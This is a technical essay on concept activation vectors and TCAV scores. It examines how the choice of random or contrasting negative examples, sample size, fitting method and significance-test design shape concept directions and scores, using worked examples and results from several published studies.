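Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which every image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. In the simple version, the objects are red, green or blue. The positive images for "red" contain four red objects of random shape and texture, and the negatives are random images from the dataset. For each concept, they trained 30 vectors against different random sets and averaged the cosines between them.

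Vectors for mutually exclusive properties often had negative cosine similarity to each other. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the red vector also encodes "not blue" and "not green". They think this happens because the network's training favours opposed directions for such properties.

The random pool could produce the same result by itself. Suppose a layer has one activation per colour, equal to the share of the objects with that colour. The positive images for red sit at (1, 0, 0). If the colours are equally common, random images average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and red minus random is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The blue vector is (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and its cosine with the red one is −1/2. Nothing in this layer opposes red to blue. The minus signs come from the green and blue objects among the negatives. Other pools give other answers:

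| Negatives | Red vector | Blue vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, colours equally common | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | −1/2 |
| Colourless objects | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Random, but 10% red, 60% green, 30% blue | (0.9, −0.6, −0.3) | (−0.1, −0.6, 0.7) | 0.06 |

In the bottom row, the red and blue vectors are slightly similar because both now encode "not green". A pool of photographs with a lot of grass could have this effect.

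With *k* equally common colours, the cosine is −1/(*k* − 1), which predicts −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for the six in the standard version of Elements. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in the standard version, and their sizes varied roughly with the number of concepts in each group. But this pattern fits both explanations. The average cosine among *k* directions can't be lower than −1/(*k* − 1), so a network that separated its colour directions as much as possible would also produce it.

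Colourless negatives could help distinguish the two explanations. The cosine should rise to about 0 if the pool made it negative, but stay negative if the network encodes the colours in opposing directions. The test would be imperfect because a network trained on Elements has never processed a grey object and might respond to one oddly.

The distinction can change a TCAV score. Suppose a class's score ignores red and green but falls as blue increases, so that its gradient is (0, 0, −1) for every image. With random negatives, the sensitivity to red is +1/3, so the TCAV score is 1. With colourless negatives, the sensitivity and the TCAV score are both 0. The first result correctly implies that repainting an average object red would raise the class score, because it would remove some blue, but it does not mean that the network looks for red in this class.

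### Concept examples among the negatives

A random pool usually contains some examples of the concept. In the simple version of Elements, where colours are equally common, only about 1% of random images have four red objects, but about 80% have at least one red object. A reader might worry that these images cancel the concept out.

For a difference of means, they mostly do no harm. Suppose a fraction ε of the pool has the same distribution as the positive set, with mean μ₊, and the rest has mean μ₀. Then

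μ₊ − [(1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₊] = (1 − ε)(μ₊ − μ₀).

The vector shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε but keeps its direction, so the TCAV score stays the same. In Elements, removing every red object from the pool changes the red vector from (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) to (1, −1/2, −1/2), which is longer but points the same way. The vector therefore keeps its "not blue" component even when the concept is removed from the negatives.

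The income data that Wenkmann and Garreau use contain an extreme case. They define the concepts "female" and "male" by the sex recorded in each row, and the general recipe draws negatives from the same data. If a third of the rows were women, the female vector would be two-thirds of the difference between women and men, and the male vector would be one-third of the same difference, reversed. With enough data, the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the proportions. Their TCAV scores then add up to 1, unless some sensitivities are zero, so testing the second concept adds no information. In a small sample, the shorter vector is also less reliable, because its sampling error is not proportionally smaller.

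The direction does change when the hidden examples differ systematically from the curated ones. Return to the layer with one activation for stripes and one for outdoor scenes. Let the curated striped images have mean (3, 1) and the stripe-free part of the pool (0, 0), and suppose the striped images in the pool are mostly zebras and tigers on grass, with mean (3, 6). If they make up 10% of the pool, the CAV is

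(3, 1) − 0.1 × (3, 6) = (2.7, 0.4),

which is about 10 degrees away from (3, 1). With 1%, the turn is less than one degree. With the gradient (1, 2) used earlier, the sensitivity becomes negative only when they make up more than a third of the pool.

How much this matters depends on how common the concept is. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a uniform draw of 1,000 photographs should include about one zebra, plus an unknown number of striped shirts and awnings. Sky and people will appear far more often, and the sky in a holiday photograph may look quite different from the sky in a curated set.

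The formula holds only for the difference of means. Support vector machines, and logistic regression with very many negatives, give more influence to negatives that resemble the concept. Even a small share of striped pictures among the negatives can therefore turn the vectors from these methods more than it would turn a difference of means.

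## Drawing the random images again, or drawing more

Even after an analyst chooses a pool of random images, the vector depends on which images are sampled from it for training. Drawing the negatives again, or drawing more of them, helps determine how much the vectors from different samples disagree, but not whether the pool was the right contrast for the concept. The main experiments on the stability of CAVs address only the disagreement between vectors.

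### Early measurements of the instability

In the Cambridge master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) measured how much the zebra class's score for stripes changes when the random photographs change. Martin drew ten negative sets of 50 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and, for each set, split the images into training and test portions in ten ways, which gave 100 scores per method. The network was Inception V3, in which mixed6 is a middle layer and mixed9 is a late one.

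| Method | mixed6, mean score (standard deviation) | mixed9, mean score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, one fit | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
| Support vector machine, average of 100 fits | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
| Difference of means, 50 negatives | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of means, 500 negatives | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

In mixed9, the scores for a single support vector machine average about 0.48, with one standard deviation either side reaching about 0.20 and 0.76. Stripes could therefore appear to count against "zebra" in one run and in favour of it in the next. When Martin kept the same negative set and changed only the split, the scores stayed fairly close together, so most of the spread between runs came from changing the negatives.

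Some of the noise comes from the fitting procedure. The standard code fits the support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, which is approximate and partly random, so the same images can give different vectors. Averaging 100 fits removed about two thirds of the variance in mixed9. The difference of means, which has no random step, did even better.

Using ten times as many negatives halved the standard deviation in mixed9. If the negatives had been the only source of variation, it should have fallen by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. But each new split also changed which striped pictures Martin trained on, and extra negatives don't reduce the variation this causes.

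In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) found a large spread in a different task, using concept vectors to search for photographs. They measured recall, the share of relevant photographs that the search found. For a "tail" vector in the network VGG16, which was supposed to find two kinds of cat, recall ranged from 18% to 86% across 50 random seeds.

However, their negatives were probably random noise rather than photographs. The published algorithm feeds the network random tensors, which are arrays of random numbers the size of an image. The range from 18% to 86% therefore shows how unstable a vector trained against noise can be, but it is weak evidence about vectors trained against random photographs.

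Soni and colleagues proposed two remedies. The adversarial variant slightly alters each concept image and each random array so that the network becomes more confident in whatever class it already predicts. The two groups usually get different predictions, so this should push their activations apart. The orthogonalised variant does the same and then removes from each random activation the part that lies in the space spanned by the concept activations. It draws its negatives from what is left. Both variants also average the vectors from ten classifiers. The standard deviations of recall, in percentage points, were:

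| Network and concept | Original CAV | Adversarial | Orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 11.08 | 3.44 | 3.49 |
| VGG16, tail | 20.85 | 6.40 | 12.88 |
| ResNet-18, fins | 19.28 | 6.04 | 12.29 |
| ResNet-18, tail | 14.79 | 4.17 | 6.67 |
| ResNet-18, fur | 17.87 | 4.62 | 8.11 |
| AlexNet, fins | 22.16 | 11.02 | 7.58 |
| AlexNet, tail | 14.56 | 5.23 | 11.09 |

(The table omits fur for VGG16 and AlexNet, because the published figures for the two networks are identical throughout, which looks like a copying error. The abstract also credits the improvement from 20.85 to 6.4 to the orthogonalised variant, whereas the detailed results list it under the adversarial one.)

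It isn't clear how much the adversarial step contributed. If recall behaved like an average of ten independent values, averaging alone would cut the standard deviation from 20.85 to about 6.6. The average recall for "tail" also rose from 52% to 81% with the adversarial variant, so the new vectors differ from the old ones in more than their noise. Altering the negatives, or removing part of their activations, changes what the concept is contrasted with.

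### How quickly the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how fast the noise should shrink as the number of negatives, *N*, grows, and then tested the prediction. They kept the concept examples fixed and varied *N* from 10 to 300. At each value of *N* they trained 50 vectors, each on negatives freshly drawn with replacement from a pool of 1,000 images or, for text, up to 50,000 examples. They then summed the variance of each entry across the 50 vectors. They repeated the procedure ten times for each of their four kinds of data.

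The covariance formula for the difference of means implies that the noise from the negatives falls as 1/*N*. For penalised logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the vector's deviation from its limit direction, multiplied by √*N*, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. The variance therefore also falls as 1/*N* when *N* is large. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vector converges to a limit. They derived a similar result for support vector machines.

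The rate is the same in each case, but the starting level can differ enormously, and a logistic vector that depends on a rare kind of negative needs many draws. In the earlier example of a layer with one activation, the concept's mean is 1 and the negatives are either 0 or 2. If a share *p* of the negatives are 2, the variance of the unpenalised logistic estimate is about 1/(4*Np*(1 − *p*)), which is 2.8/*N* when *p* is 10% and 25/*N* when *p* is 1%. When *p* is 1%, a draw of 100 negatives has a 37% chance of containing no 2s, in which case the fit has no finite solution.

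Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline in their experiments as roughly 1/*N* and fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the part that remains however many negatives are used. The table below gives the values of these curves at 10 and 300 negatives for one layer of the image network ResNet-50 and one layer of a text classifier. For the scores, it gives the square root of the fitted variance.

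| Data and method | Variance of the vector, 10 → 300 negatives | Standard deviation of the TCAV score, 10 → 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Images, logistic regression | 0.87 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Images, support vector machine | 0.79 → 0.50 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Images, difference of means | 0.73 → 0.03 | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| Text, logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.15 |
| Text, support vector machine | 0.60 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.19 |
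| Text, difference of means | 0.33 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.04 |

If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/*N*, it would fall thirtyfold over this range. It falls by nearly that much with the difference of means, but by less than half with the support vector machine, which the original code uses by default. "Roughly 1/*N*" therefore overstates the decline for the support vector machine.

Randomness in the fitting is an obvious possible source of the variation. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on their income network and found that curves for different starting seeds nearly overlapped, so they concluded that the random negatives were the main source. But the curves would also overlap if every seed added the same amount of noise. Martin's averaging experiment, on a much larger network, is more direct evidence that the fitting contributes to the variation.

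Schmalwasser and colleagues kept 60 concept images fixed, redrew 60 random photographs 30 times, and measured the cosine between the resulting vectors. In ResNet-50, the average cosine between two draws was 0.82 for FastCAV (an angle of about 35 degrees) and 0.40 for the support vector machine (about 66 degrees). The two methods' vectors were more similar to each other (0.84) than the support vector machine's vectors were when the photographs changed.

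They attribute this to randomness in fitting the support vector machine, and to FastCAV changing between draws only through an average. In a smaller rerun, ridge regression, which has an exact solution, reached only 0.60 and logistic regression 0.65, so random fitting can't be the whole explanation. These methods also use how the negatives vary together, which is hard to estimate from 60 photographs.

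### Why the score can stay unstable

In most of the settings that Wenkmann and Garreau tried, the variance of the TCAV score either stayed about the same or fell and then levelled off, even though the vector kept getting steadier. They attribute this mainly to borderline points, the inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero.

Suppose a zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 0.1 under the limit direction, and the variance of that sensitivity across draws of *N* negatives is 1/*N*. The sign is negative in 38% of draws with 10 negatives, 16% with 100, and 2% with 400. If the sensitivity under the limit direction is exactly zero, the sign is negative in half of draws, however large *N* becomes.

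The score varies more when borderline photographs flip together. If 20 out of 100 photographs are borderline and flip independently, the score has a standard deviation of only 0.02. If they have similar gradients and all flip at once, it is 0.10. This probably happened in Martin's results. In mixed10, the layer after mixed9, the score of "grassland" for the lion class had a standard deviation of 0.295 with 50 negatives and still 0.258 with 500, even with the difference of means. Only pooling and the final classifier follow that layer, as in two of the skin-cancer networks, so different lion photographs should have similar gradients.

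Borderline points probably don't explain all of the remaining variation in the score. Sensitivities of exactly zero should be rare in most layers, and a small nonzero one stops changing sign once there are enough negatives. The plateau also depends heavily on the method, as the table above shows. In the text classifier with 300 negatives, the score's standard deviation was 0.19 with the support vector machine and 0.04 with the difference of means. For both kinds of data, the methods with the most variable vectors also had the most variable scores. Some of the variation may therefore come from vectors that haven't converged.

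The size of the problem also varies. In the ResNet-50 layer, a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.06 would rarely change a conclusion. On the income data, the fitted curves for the support vector machine level off at standard deviations between 0.23 and 0.31, which makes a single score close to useless.

### More negatives or more runs

For a stable vector, for instance to steer a network's output, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means and as many negatives as the available computing power allows. Doubling the negatives halves the vector's variance. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the negatives into several sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores.

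With *s* independent runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/*s*, whether or not there are borderline points. Wenkmann and Garreau checked this by dividing 2,000 random images into different numbers of sets, and the average varied less when the sets were smaller and more numerous. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs multiplied the running time by about 1.5.

This advice concerns only variance, and with very small sets the average can settle on a different value. Suppose every zebra photograph is like the one above, with a sensitivity of 0.1 under the limit direction, so that the score under that direction is 1. An analyst who divides 2,000 negatives into 200 sets of 10 will get an average score of about 0.62, because each photograph has a positive sensitivity in 62% of the runs. Five sets of 400 would give about 0.98. Averaging scores is not the same as averaging vectors,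 and noise in the vectors pulls a score like this one towards 0.5.

In practice, the shift may be small at ordinary set sizes. Martin compared 50 negatives with 500 for four class-concept pairs in five layers, using the difference of means. The average scores differed by at most 0.03 in 19 of the 20 cases, and by 0.07 in the other. So the recommendation to use a "modest" number of negatives per run seems safe for 50 negatives but less safe for 10.

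To choose a set size, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured accuracy in late layers of three networks while varying the number of concept images and random images together. Accuracy stayed high with more than 60 of each, and they recommend at least 60 examples per concept. Because both sets grew at once, the test can't show how many negatives are enough for a fixed set of concept images. They then kept 60 images in each set and varied the number of random sets. Average accuracy hardly changed, though it became less variable with more sets, and they used 100 sets in their final experiment.

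A classifier can be accurate even when its vector changes a lot from one draw to the next. With 60 images in each set, a support vector machine in ResNet-50 separated concept images from random ones with 87% accuracy on average, but its vectors from different draws were about 66 degrees apart. In a space with so many dimensions, many boundaries can separate the same two groups. An analyst who plans to use the vector's direction should therefore redraw the negatives and compare the results.

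### What more draws leave unchanged

In the image experiments by Wenkmann and Garreau, every draw came from the same 1,000 photographs, so the vectors were converging to the limit direction for those 1,000. A different thousand from ImageNet would have a slightly different limit. Martin's negatives also came from ImageNet, though from a larger collection. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the negatives were textures, or photographs of only grassland.

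Even when all the negatives come from a single pool, a score that is steady across draws can still depend on the method used to compute the vector. In Martin's detailed results for lions and grassland in mixed9, with 50 negatives per set, the average score was 0.38 for logistic regression (standard deviation 0.12) and 0.84 for the difference of means (standard deviation 0.07). Repeating either analysis would mostly reproduce its result, even though the two averages are on opposite sides of 0.5.

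Switching to a different pool of negatives can also have effects that you couldn't predict by redrawing from the old one. For a network trained on chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced random X-rays with ones that an automatic labeller had marked as lacking the concept. Accuracy fell with all three methods they tested, though they had expected an improvement. They suspect a problem with how they sampled the negatives.

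A sensitivity can keep the same sign each time the negatives are redrawn and still depend on an arbitrary choice of pool. In the two-activation layer for stripes and outdoor scenes, the striped images have mean (3, 1) and the gradient is (1, 2). Suppose the outdoor negatives have mean (0, 3), and each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 3. With 10 negatives, the sensitivity to the difference-of-means CAV averages −1 with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so nearly a third of draws give a positive sign. With 1,000 negatives, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and almost every draw gives a negative sign. But 1,000 negatives from a pool with mean (0, 0) and the same spread would give an average sensitivity of +5, also with a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst using either pool could redraw the 1,000 negatives many times without seeing the sign change.

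## Comparing concepts with each other instead of with random images

An analyst can also use examples of another concept, instead of random images, as the negatives. Kim and colleagues call the resulting vector a relative CAV. To build one, the analyst trains the classifier to separate examples of concept C from examples of concept D. An image's position along the vector indicates whether it is more like C or D. Kim and colleagues proposed relative CAVs for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose separately trained vectors are often similar.

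The method extends to groups of concepts. Given pictures of striped, dotted and meshed textures, the analyst trains the striped vector using the dotted and meshed pictures together as negative examples, then trains the dotted and meshed vectors the same way.

When a concept vector is trained against other concepts, those concepts can affect how it ranks images. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of corgis by their similarity to a striped vector. The highest-ranked photographs contained striped objects, such as vertical blinds in the background. The lowest-ranked ones showed checkered or knitted patterns, probably because those textures were the negatives. This vector would therefore rank a corgi on a knitted blanket below a corgi in front of a blank wall, even though neither photograph contains stripes.

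### What the zebra figure shows

Kim and colleagues' main figure for image classifiers, which includes red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, uses relative scores that compare concepts with each other. It supports the claim that the zebra score tends to rise when activations move away from other textures and towards stripes. This is a useful check because, if the network recognised zebras by any busy pattern, moving from dots towards stripes should not raise the score.

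A high relative score could mean that stripes raise the zebra score, or that stripes have no effect and the other textures lower it. It therefore isn't enough to conclude that stripes raise the zebra score compared with an ordinary photograph.

The scores in a group also constrain each other. With the difference of means, the relative CAV for a texture points from the average of all the images in the group, *m̄*, towards the average for that texture, *x̄ᵢ*. If the group has *N* images and the texture has *nᵢ* of them, the vector is

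*N*/(*N* − *nᵢ*) × (*x̄ᵢ* − *m̄*).

The differences *x̄ᵢ* − *m̄*, weighted by *nᵢ*, add up to zero. So for any zebra photograph, at least one texture has a positive sensitivity and at least one has a negative sensitivity, unless all of them are zero. Even if all three textures helped the zebra class, at least one would appear to hurt it. This constraint doesn't hold exactly for support vector machines, but a low relative score for "dotted" is still poor evidence that dots hurt the zebra class.

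Relative training also changes what classifier accuracy measures. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy at each layer using classifiers that separated one concept from others in its group, such as stripes from zigzags and dots. The high accuracy for colours therefore shows how easily classifiers can separate one colour from another using the network's activations, which is a different task from separating colour patches from photographs.

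### Why the random images cancel

Let *r̄* be the average activation of a set of random images. For the difference of means,

*x̄*_C − *x̄*_D = (*x̄*_C − *r̄*) − (*x̄*_D − *r̄*).

The relative CAV on the left is the C vector minus the D vector, both trained against the same random images. The *r̄* terms cancel, so a badly chosen random pool can't affect the comparison.

Anything that C and D share cancels as well. In the earlier constructed layer with a close-up activation, training against photographs gave (1, 0, 2) for striped and (0, 1, 2) for dotted. The relative vector is (1, −1, 0), which has no close-up component but encodes "not dotted".

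The identity applies to the vectors before they are scaled to length one, but not to TCAV scores. If stripes and dots both score 0 against random images, subtracting the scores gives 0, but stripes could still score 1 against dots. If the analyst draws separate random sets for C and D, the difference between the two sets' averages remains as noise.

A direct comparison avoids that noise but adds some from the examples of D. An analyst with 50 dotted textures can't easily reduce this noise by adding thousands more, because someone has to find and label them. Schnoor and colleagues consider it easy to match the number of negatives to the number of concept examples, because non-concept examples are usually easy to obtain, but this applies more to random photographs than to dotted textures.

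Researchers who study language models often subtract the same baseline from every concept's activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in the model Gemma 3 27B by taking its activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average activations for 100 unrelated nouns. Subtracting one of these vectors from another cancels the baseline. But the baseline still affects the result of adding a single vector to the model's activations, because this also moves them away from the nouns' average.

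The shared baseline also affects how similar the vectors look. If the nouns' average lies close to the average of the 500 concepts, subtracting it centres the vectors and pushes the mean cosine between them towards zero, whatever the concepts are. The observed mean of 0.032 therefore may not show that the concepts are mostly unrelated. The standard deviation of the cosines is more informative. It was 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions, so many pairs of concepts must be clearly similar or clearly opposed.

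### Why trained classifiers can differ

The cancellation need not hold exactly when a classifier also uses how the activations vary together. With very many Gaussian negatives and no penalty, logistic regression gives Σ_R⁻¹(*x̄*_C − *r̄*) for C against random images and Σ_R⁻¹(*x̄*_D − *r̄*) for D, where Σ_R is the covariance of the random images. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

Σ_R⁻¹(*x̄*_C − *x̄*_D).

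The mean of the random images no longer appears, but their covariance remains. Training C directly against very many examples of D instead gives Σ_D⁻¹(*x̄*_C − *x̄*_D).

Comparing C with D can give a sensitivity of the opposite sign from comparing C with random images. In the two-activation layer for stripes and outdoor scenes, suppose the averages of C and D differ by (3, 1). As in the earlier table for that layer, the sensitivity is then +5 if the two activations are uncorrelated across the D images, while random images in which the activations have a correlation of 0.8 give −1.67.

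With fewer negatives, the covariance of the concept images also influences each fit, so even *r̄* may not cancel completely. A support vector machine further complicates the cancellation, because the random images nearest to the stripes can differ from those nearest to the dots. Ridge regression with a strong penalty and sets of equal size behaves almost like the difference of means, so *r̄* nearly cancels. For any other classifier, an analyst can compute the vector both ways and measure the angle between the results.

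### Stripes against dots, mesh and random images

In a constructed example, the mean effect of a set of images is the dot product of the gradient of the zebra score and the set's average activations. If the concept vector is the difference of means, the sensitivity is the mean effect of the positive set minus that of the negative set, so changing the negatives can change the sensitivity even when the positives stay the same.

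In a hypothetical example, the effects are 2 for stripes, 1 for dots, 0 for mesh and 3 for random images. Random images could plausibly have the highest effect because some of them contain grass or animals, which flat textures don't.

The sensitivity to stripes is 2 − (1 + 0)/2 = +1.5 when the negative examples are an equal mix of dots and mesh, and 2 − 3 = −1 when they are random images. If every zebra photograph has the same gradient, the TCAV score is 1 with the dots and mesh and 0 with the random images.

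If we add a fourth concept, grassland, with an effect of 8, the negatives for stripes become dots, mesh and grassland. Their average effect is (1 + 0 + 8)/3 = 3, so the sensitivity to stripes falls to −1, even though the striped pictures and the network haven't changed.

| Concept | Mean effect | Against random images | Against the other two textures | Against the other textures and grassland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
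| Stripes | 2 | −1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Dots | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2.33 |
| Mesh | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −3.67 |

In every column, stripes rank first, dots second and mesh third. Changing the negatives moves the zero point, but it doesn't change the order of these unscaled sensitivities if the concept sets are equally large. The TCAV score can fail to preserve this order because it uses only the signs of the sensitivities. All three textures score 0 against random images, while stripes score 1 and the other two score 0 when the textures are compared with each other.

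Grassland can have this effect even when it makes up less than a third of the pool. If dots and mesh share the rest equally, the sensitivity to stripes becomes negative once grassland makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

Gradients differ from one real zebra photograph to another, so a positive mean sensitivity doesn't guarantee a high TCAV score. The graded score that Schnoor and colleagues propose would still depend on the negative examples. With α = 1 and the same gradient for every photograph, the graded score for stripes would be 0.93 against dots and mesh, and 0.16 against random images.

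### Positive adjectives against lines of poetry

Captum's documentation defines CAVs as vectors that separate the given concepts from each other, and its usage example pairs "stripes" with "random". Captum therefore treats a random set as another concept. Given two concepts, it trains a single boundary and uses the weight vector for one concept and the reversed vector for the other. The two scores add up to 1, as in the sample output of 0.58 and 0.42, unless some sensitivities are zero. With three or more concepts, each has its own vector.

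Captum's text tutorial applies this to a network that classifies film reviews by sentiment. It compares its main concept, "Positive Adjectives", with five "Neutral" sets of random fragments from a collection of poems, rather than with negative adjectives. All the examples are seven tokens long, and a typical positive one is a word or two of praise, such as "so good", with full stops filling the remaining places. The vector therefore points from verse towards praise, and also from running text towards punctuation.

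For three favourable sentences about films, the adjectives scored high against all five sets of poems. For three unfavourable sentences, they scored lower than "Neutral". Both results concern the same number, because the network has only one output. If that number measured how favourable a text is, and the vector encoded only praise, a step towards praise should have raised it for both groups. This is true even though the difference between the groups looks like what a sentiment classifier should produce.

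The punctuation might be part of the explanation. Suppose a hypothetical layer has one activation for praise and one for filler. The positive adjectives are at (1, 5), the negative adjectives, with the same filler, are at (−1, 5), and the poems are at (0, 0). The vector for positive adjectives is then (1, 5) when the poems are the negative examples and (2, 0) when the negative adjectives are. If the gradient is (1, 0.5) for favourable sentences and (1, −0.5) for unfavourable ones, the first vector gives sensitivities of +3.5 and −1.5, while the second gives +2 for both. Three sentences per group are too few to establish whether anything like this happened in the real network, but comparing the two kinds of adjective would be an easy check.

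The tutorial also treats the "Neutral" scores as separate evidence. It runs a t-test between the five adjective scores and the five neutral scores, although each neutral score is one minus the matching adjective score, apart from any zero sensitivities. This makes the t statistic √2 times as large as it would be from testing the five adjective scores against 0.5.

### A precise question under a short name

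Kim and colleagues consider relative CAVs useful because they depend on the contrast. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) also presents them as a tool for finer comparisons, with the same example of brown and black hair. The argument is good because every CAV depends on some contrast, and a chosen contrast is at least easier to describe than the contents of a random pool. Choosing the contrast also lets the analyst hold other properties constant.

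An experiment by Nicolson and colleagues shows where this could help. In one version of their synthetic dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. The network's class for striped triangles had a high TCAV score for "red", although the class did not depend on colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using red. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to the association between the red and triangle vectors.

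Suppose a layer has one activation for red and one for triangles, and a class score depends only on triangles, with gradient (0, 1). If the red images average (1, 1) and the random images average (0.2, 0.4), the red vector is their difference, (0.8, 0.6), and the score's sensitivity to red is +0.6. If the negatives are instead green triangles, which average (0, 1), the red vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is zero. This relative comparison gives the right answer because both sets contain triangles, so the triangle activations cancel.

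The main objection to relative CAVs is that their names can mislead. Nicolson and colleagues' warning about incomplete labels applies here, because calling a relative CAV "striped" leaves out what stripes were compared with. A reader who sees a high "striped" score for zebras will probably conclude that stripes raise the zebra score. In the constructed example, that conclusion would be wrong if the reader was comparing stripes with ordinary photographs.

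Researchers working on language models also use one name for both designs. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) builds one group of "concept vectors" by subtracting the average activations for a list of baseline words, and another from 20 sentences that exemplify a concept and 20 that represent a contrasting one. Adding a vector from the first group moves the model away from an average of assorted words, whereas adding one from the second moves it away from the contrasting concept.

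The naming problem is easy to fix when there are only two concepts. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes a relative CAV as running "from" one concept "to" another, so its name includes both. For a pooled comparison, the analyst has to list the concepts in the pool and give the share of each. Otherwise, "from other textures to stripes" could describe either a vector trained against dots and mesh or one trained against dots, mesh and a texture with an effect of 8, although the two vectors give opposite signs.

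A relative score doesn't measure the effect of stripes alone, even if its name includes both concepts. A sensitivity of +1 for stripes against dots could mean that stripes have an effect of 2 and dots an effect of 1, or that stripes have an effect of −1 and dots an effect of −2. To find out whether stripes help at all, the analyst has to specify a baseline and use it as the negative set.

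## How random baseline concepts are drawn for significance tests

Analysts also use sets of random images as baseline concepts. A linear classifier returns a vector for any two sets of images, so, as Kim and colleagues warn, even a random set used as the concept produces a CAV. The TCAV score for that CAV can be far from 0.5. In a layer where every zebra photograph has the same gradient, the score is nearly always 0 or 1. A significance test is supposed to distinguish a real concept's scores from scores like these, so its result depends on how the analyst draws the random baseline concepts.

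### The published procedures

The original TCAV paper tests significance without baseline concepts. The analyst keeps the concept images fixed and retrains the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Kim and colleagues halve the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses, so the usual 0.05 becomes 0.025. They report only results that passed.

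Nicolson and colleagues describe the same test as a comparison with scores from random data, and their own version works this way. They draw random sets, 30 by default, and train a concept vector against each one, which gives 30 scores. To get the random scores, they pair the random sets with each other, using one set in place of the concept images and the other as the negatives. They then compare the concept's scores with the random ones using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and consider the concept meaningful if *p* is below 0.01. They call the mean of the random scores "the null" and judge whether a concept has a positive or negative influence by comparing its score with this mean.

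To use *ACE*, the software by Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) for the automatic method mentioned earlier, the analyst fills folders named random500_0, random500_1 and so on with random images from the dataset, which is ImageNet in their case. The instructions list the folder size as 50 to 500 images in one place and 500 in another. Ghorbani and colleagues recommend more than 20 of these random concepts, and their example command uses 40.

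The example on the page for Kim and colleagues' TCAV package sets the parameter of the same name to 2. That is enough to check that the code runs, but not for a useful t-test. For example, two scores of 0.8 and 0.9, tested against 0.5, give a *p* of about 0.09.

### What two random sets measure

Suppose an analyst draws two sets of *n* images from one pool whose activations have covariance Σ. The difference-of-means CAV, *r̄*₁ − *r̄*₂, has

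expected value 0 and covariance Σ/*n* + Σ/*n* = 2Σ/*n*.

When a vector is trained to separate two random sets from the same pool, its direction reflects only sampling noise. Its sign is also arbitrary, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector. If no sensitivities are zero, the swap turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. Both orders are equally likely, so the scores average 0.5 over many pairs, whatever the network, class or pool. The same argument applies to any classifier that treats the two sets alike.

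The symmetry of the procedure explains why Nicolson and colleagues find that their null is often very close to 0.5, so this value isn't a discovery about the network. The null can still differ from 0.5 if the analyst uses few pairs or if some sensitivities are exactly zero. If a tenth of the sensitivities were always zero, the average would be 0.45.

The spread of the random scores depends on the network and is widest when the photographs in a class have similar gradients, because their sensitivities then change sign together. Larger random sets don't reduce this spread. Increasing each set from 50 to 500 images makes the vector about a third as long, but the TCAV score doesn't depend on the vector's length.

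Pairs that reuse the same sets also provide less information than independent pairs would. Thirty sets form 435 pairs, but *r̄*₁ − *r̄*₃ is the sum of *r̄*₁ − *r̄*₂ and *r̄*₂ − *r̄*₃, so only 29 of the 435 differences can vary independently. A t-test that treats all 435 scores as independent overstates how precisely the analyst knows the null.

### Why a fixed set of random photographs can pass

Kim and colleagues sensibly reason that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across training runs, but a meaningless concept can also do so.

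Suppose an analyst picks 50 random photographs, calls them a concept and keeps them fixed while redrawing 50 negatives for each run. If μ is the pool's mean, *r̄*₀ the average of the fixed photographs and *r̄ⱼ* the average of the negatives in run *j*, then the vector is

*vⱼ* = (*r̄*₀ − μ) − (*r̄ⱼ* − μ).

The second bracket changes with every run and averages out. The first bracket is the chance error in the choice of the 50 photographs. Averaging the scores over several runs, as Wenkmann and Garreau recommend, can't remove this error because it is the same in every run.

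The shared error is large enough to matter because both brackets come from averages of 50 photographs and so contribute equally to the variance of the sensitivity. If the shared part is one standard deviation above zero, the sensitivity is positive in 84% of runs. If all the zebra photographs also have the same gradient, the average score over many runs is 0.84. Other fixed sets have different averages, and if the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, every average between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

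With 500 runs and a threshold of 0.025, any average outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. About 90% of random sets would therefore pass as concepts in such a layer. Nicolson and colleagues use a stricter version, with 30 runs, 30 independent random vectors and a threshold of 0.01. The average must then fall outside roughly 0.19 to 0.81, but more than a third of random sets would still pass.

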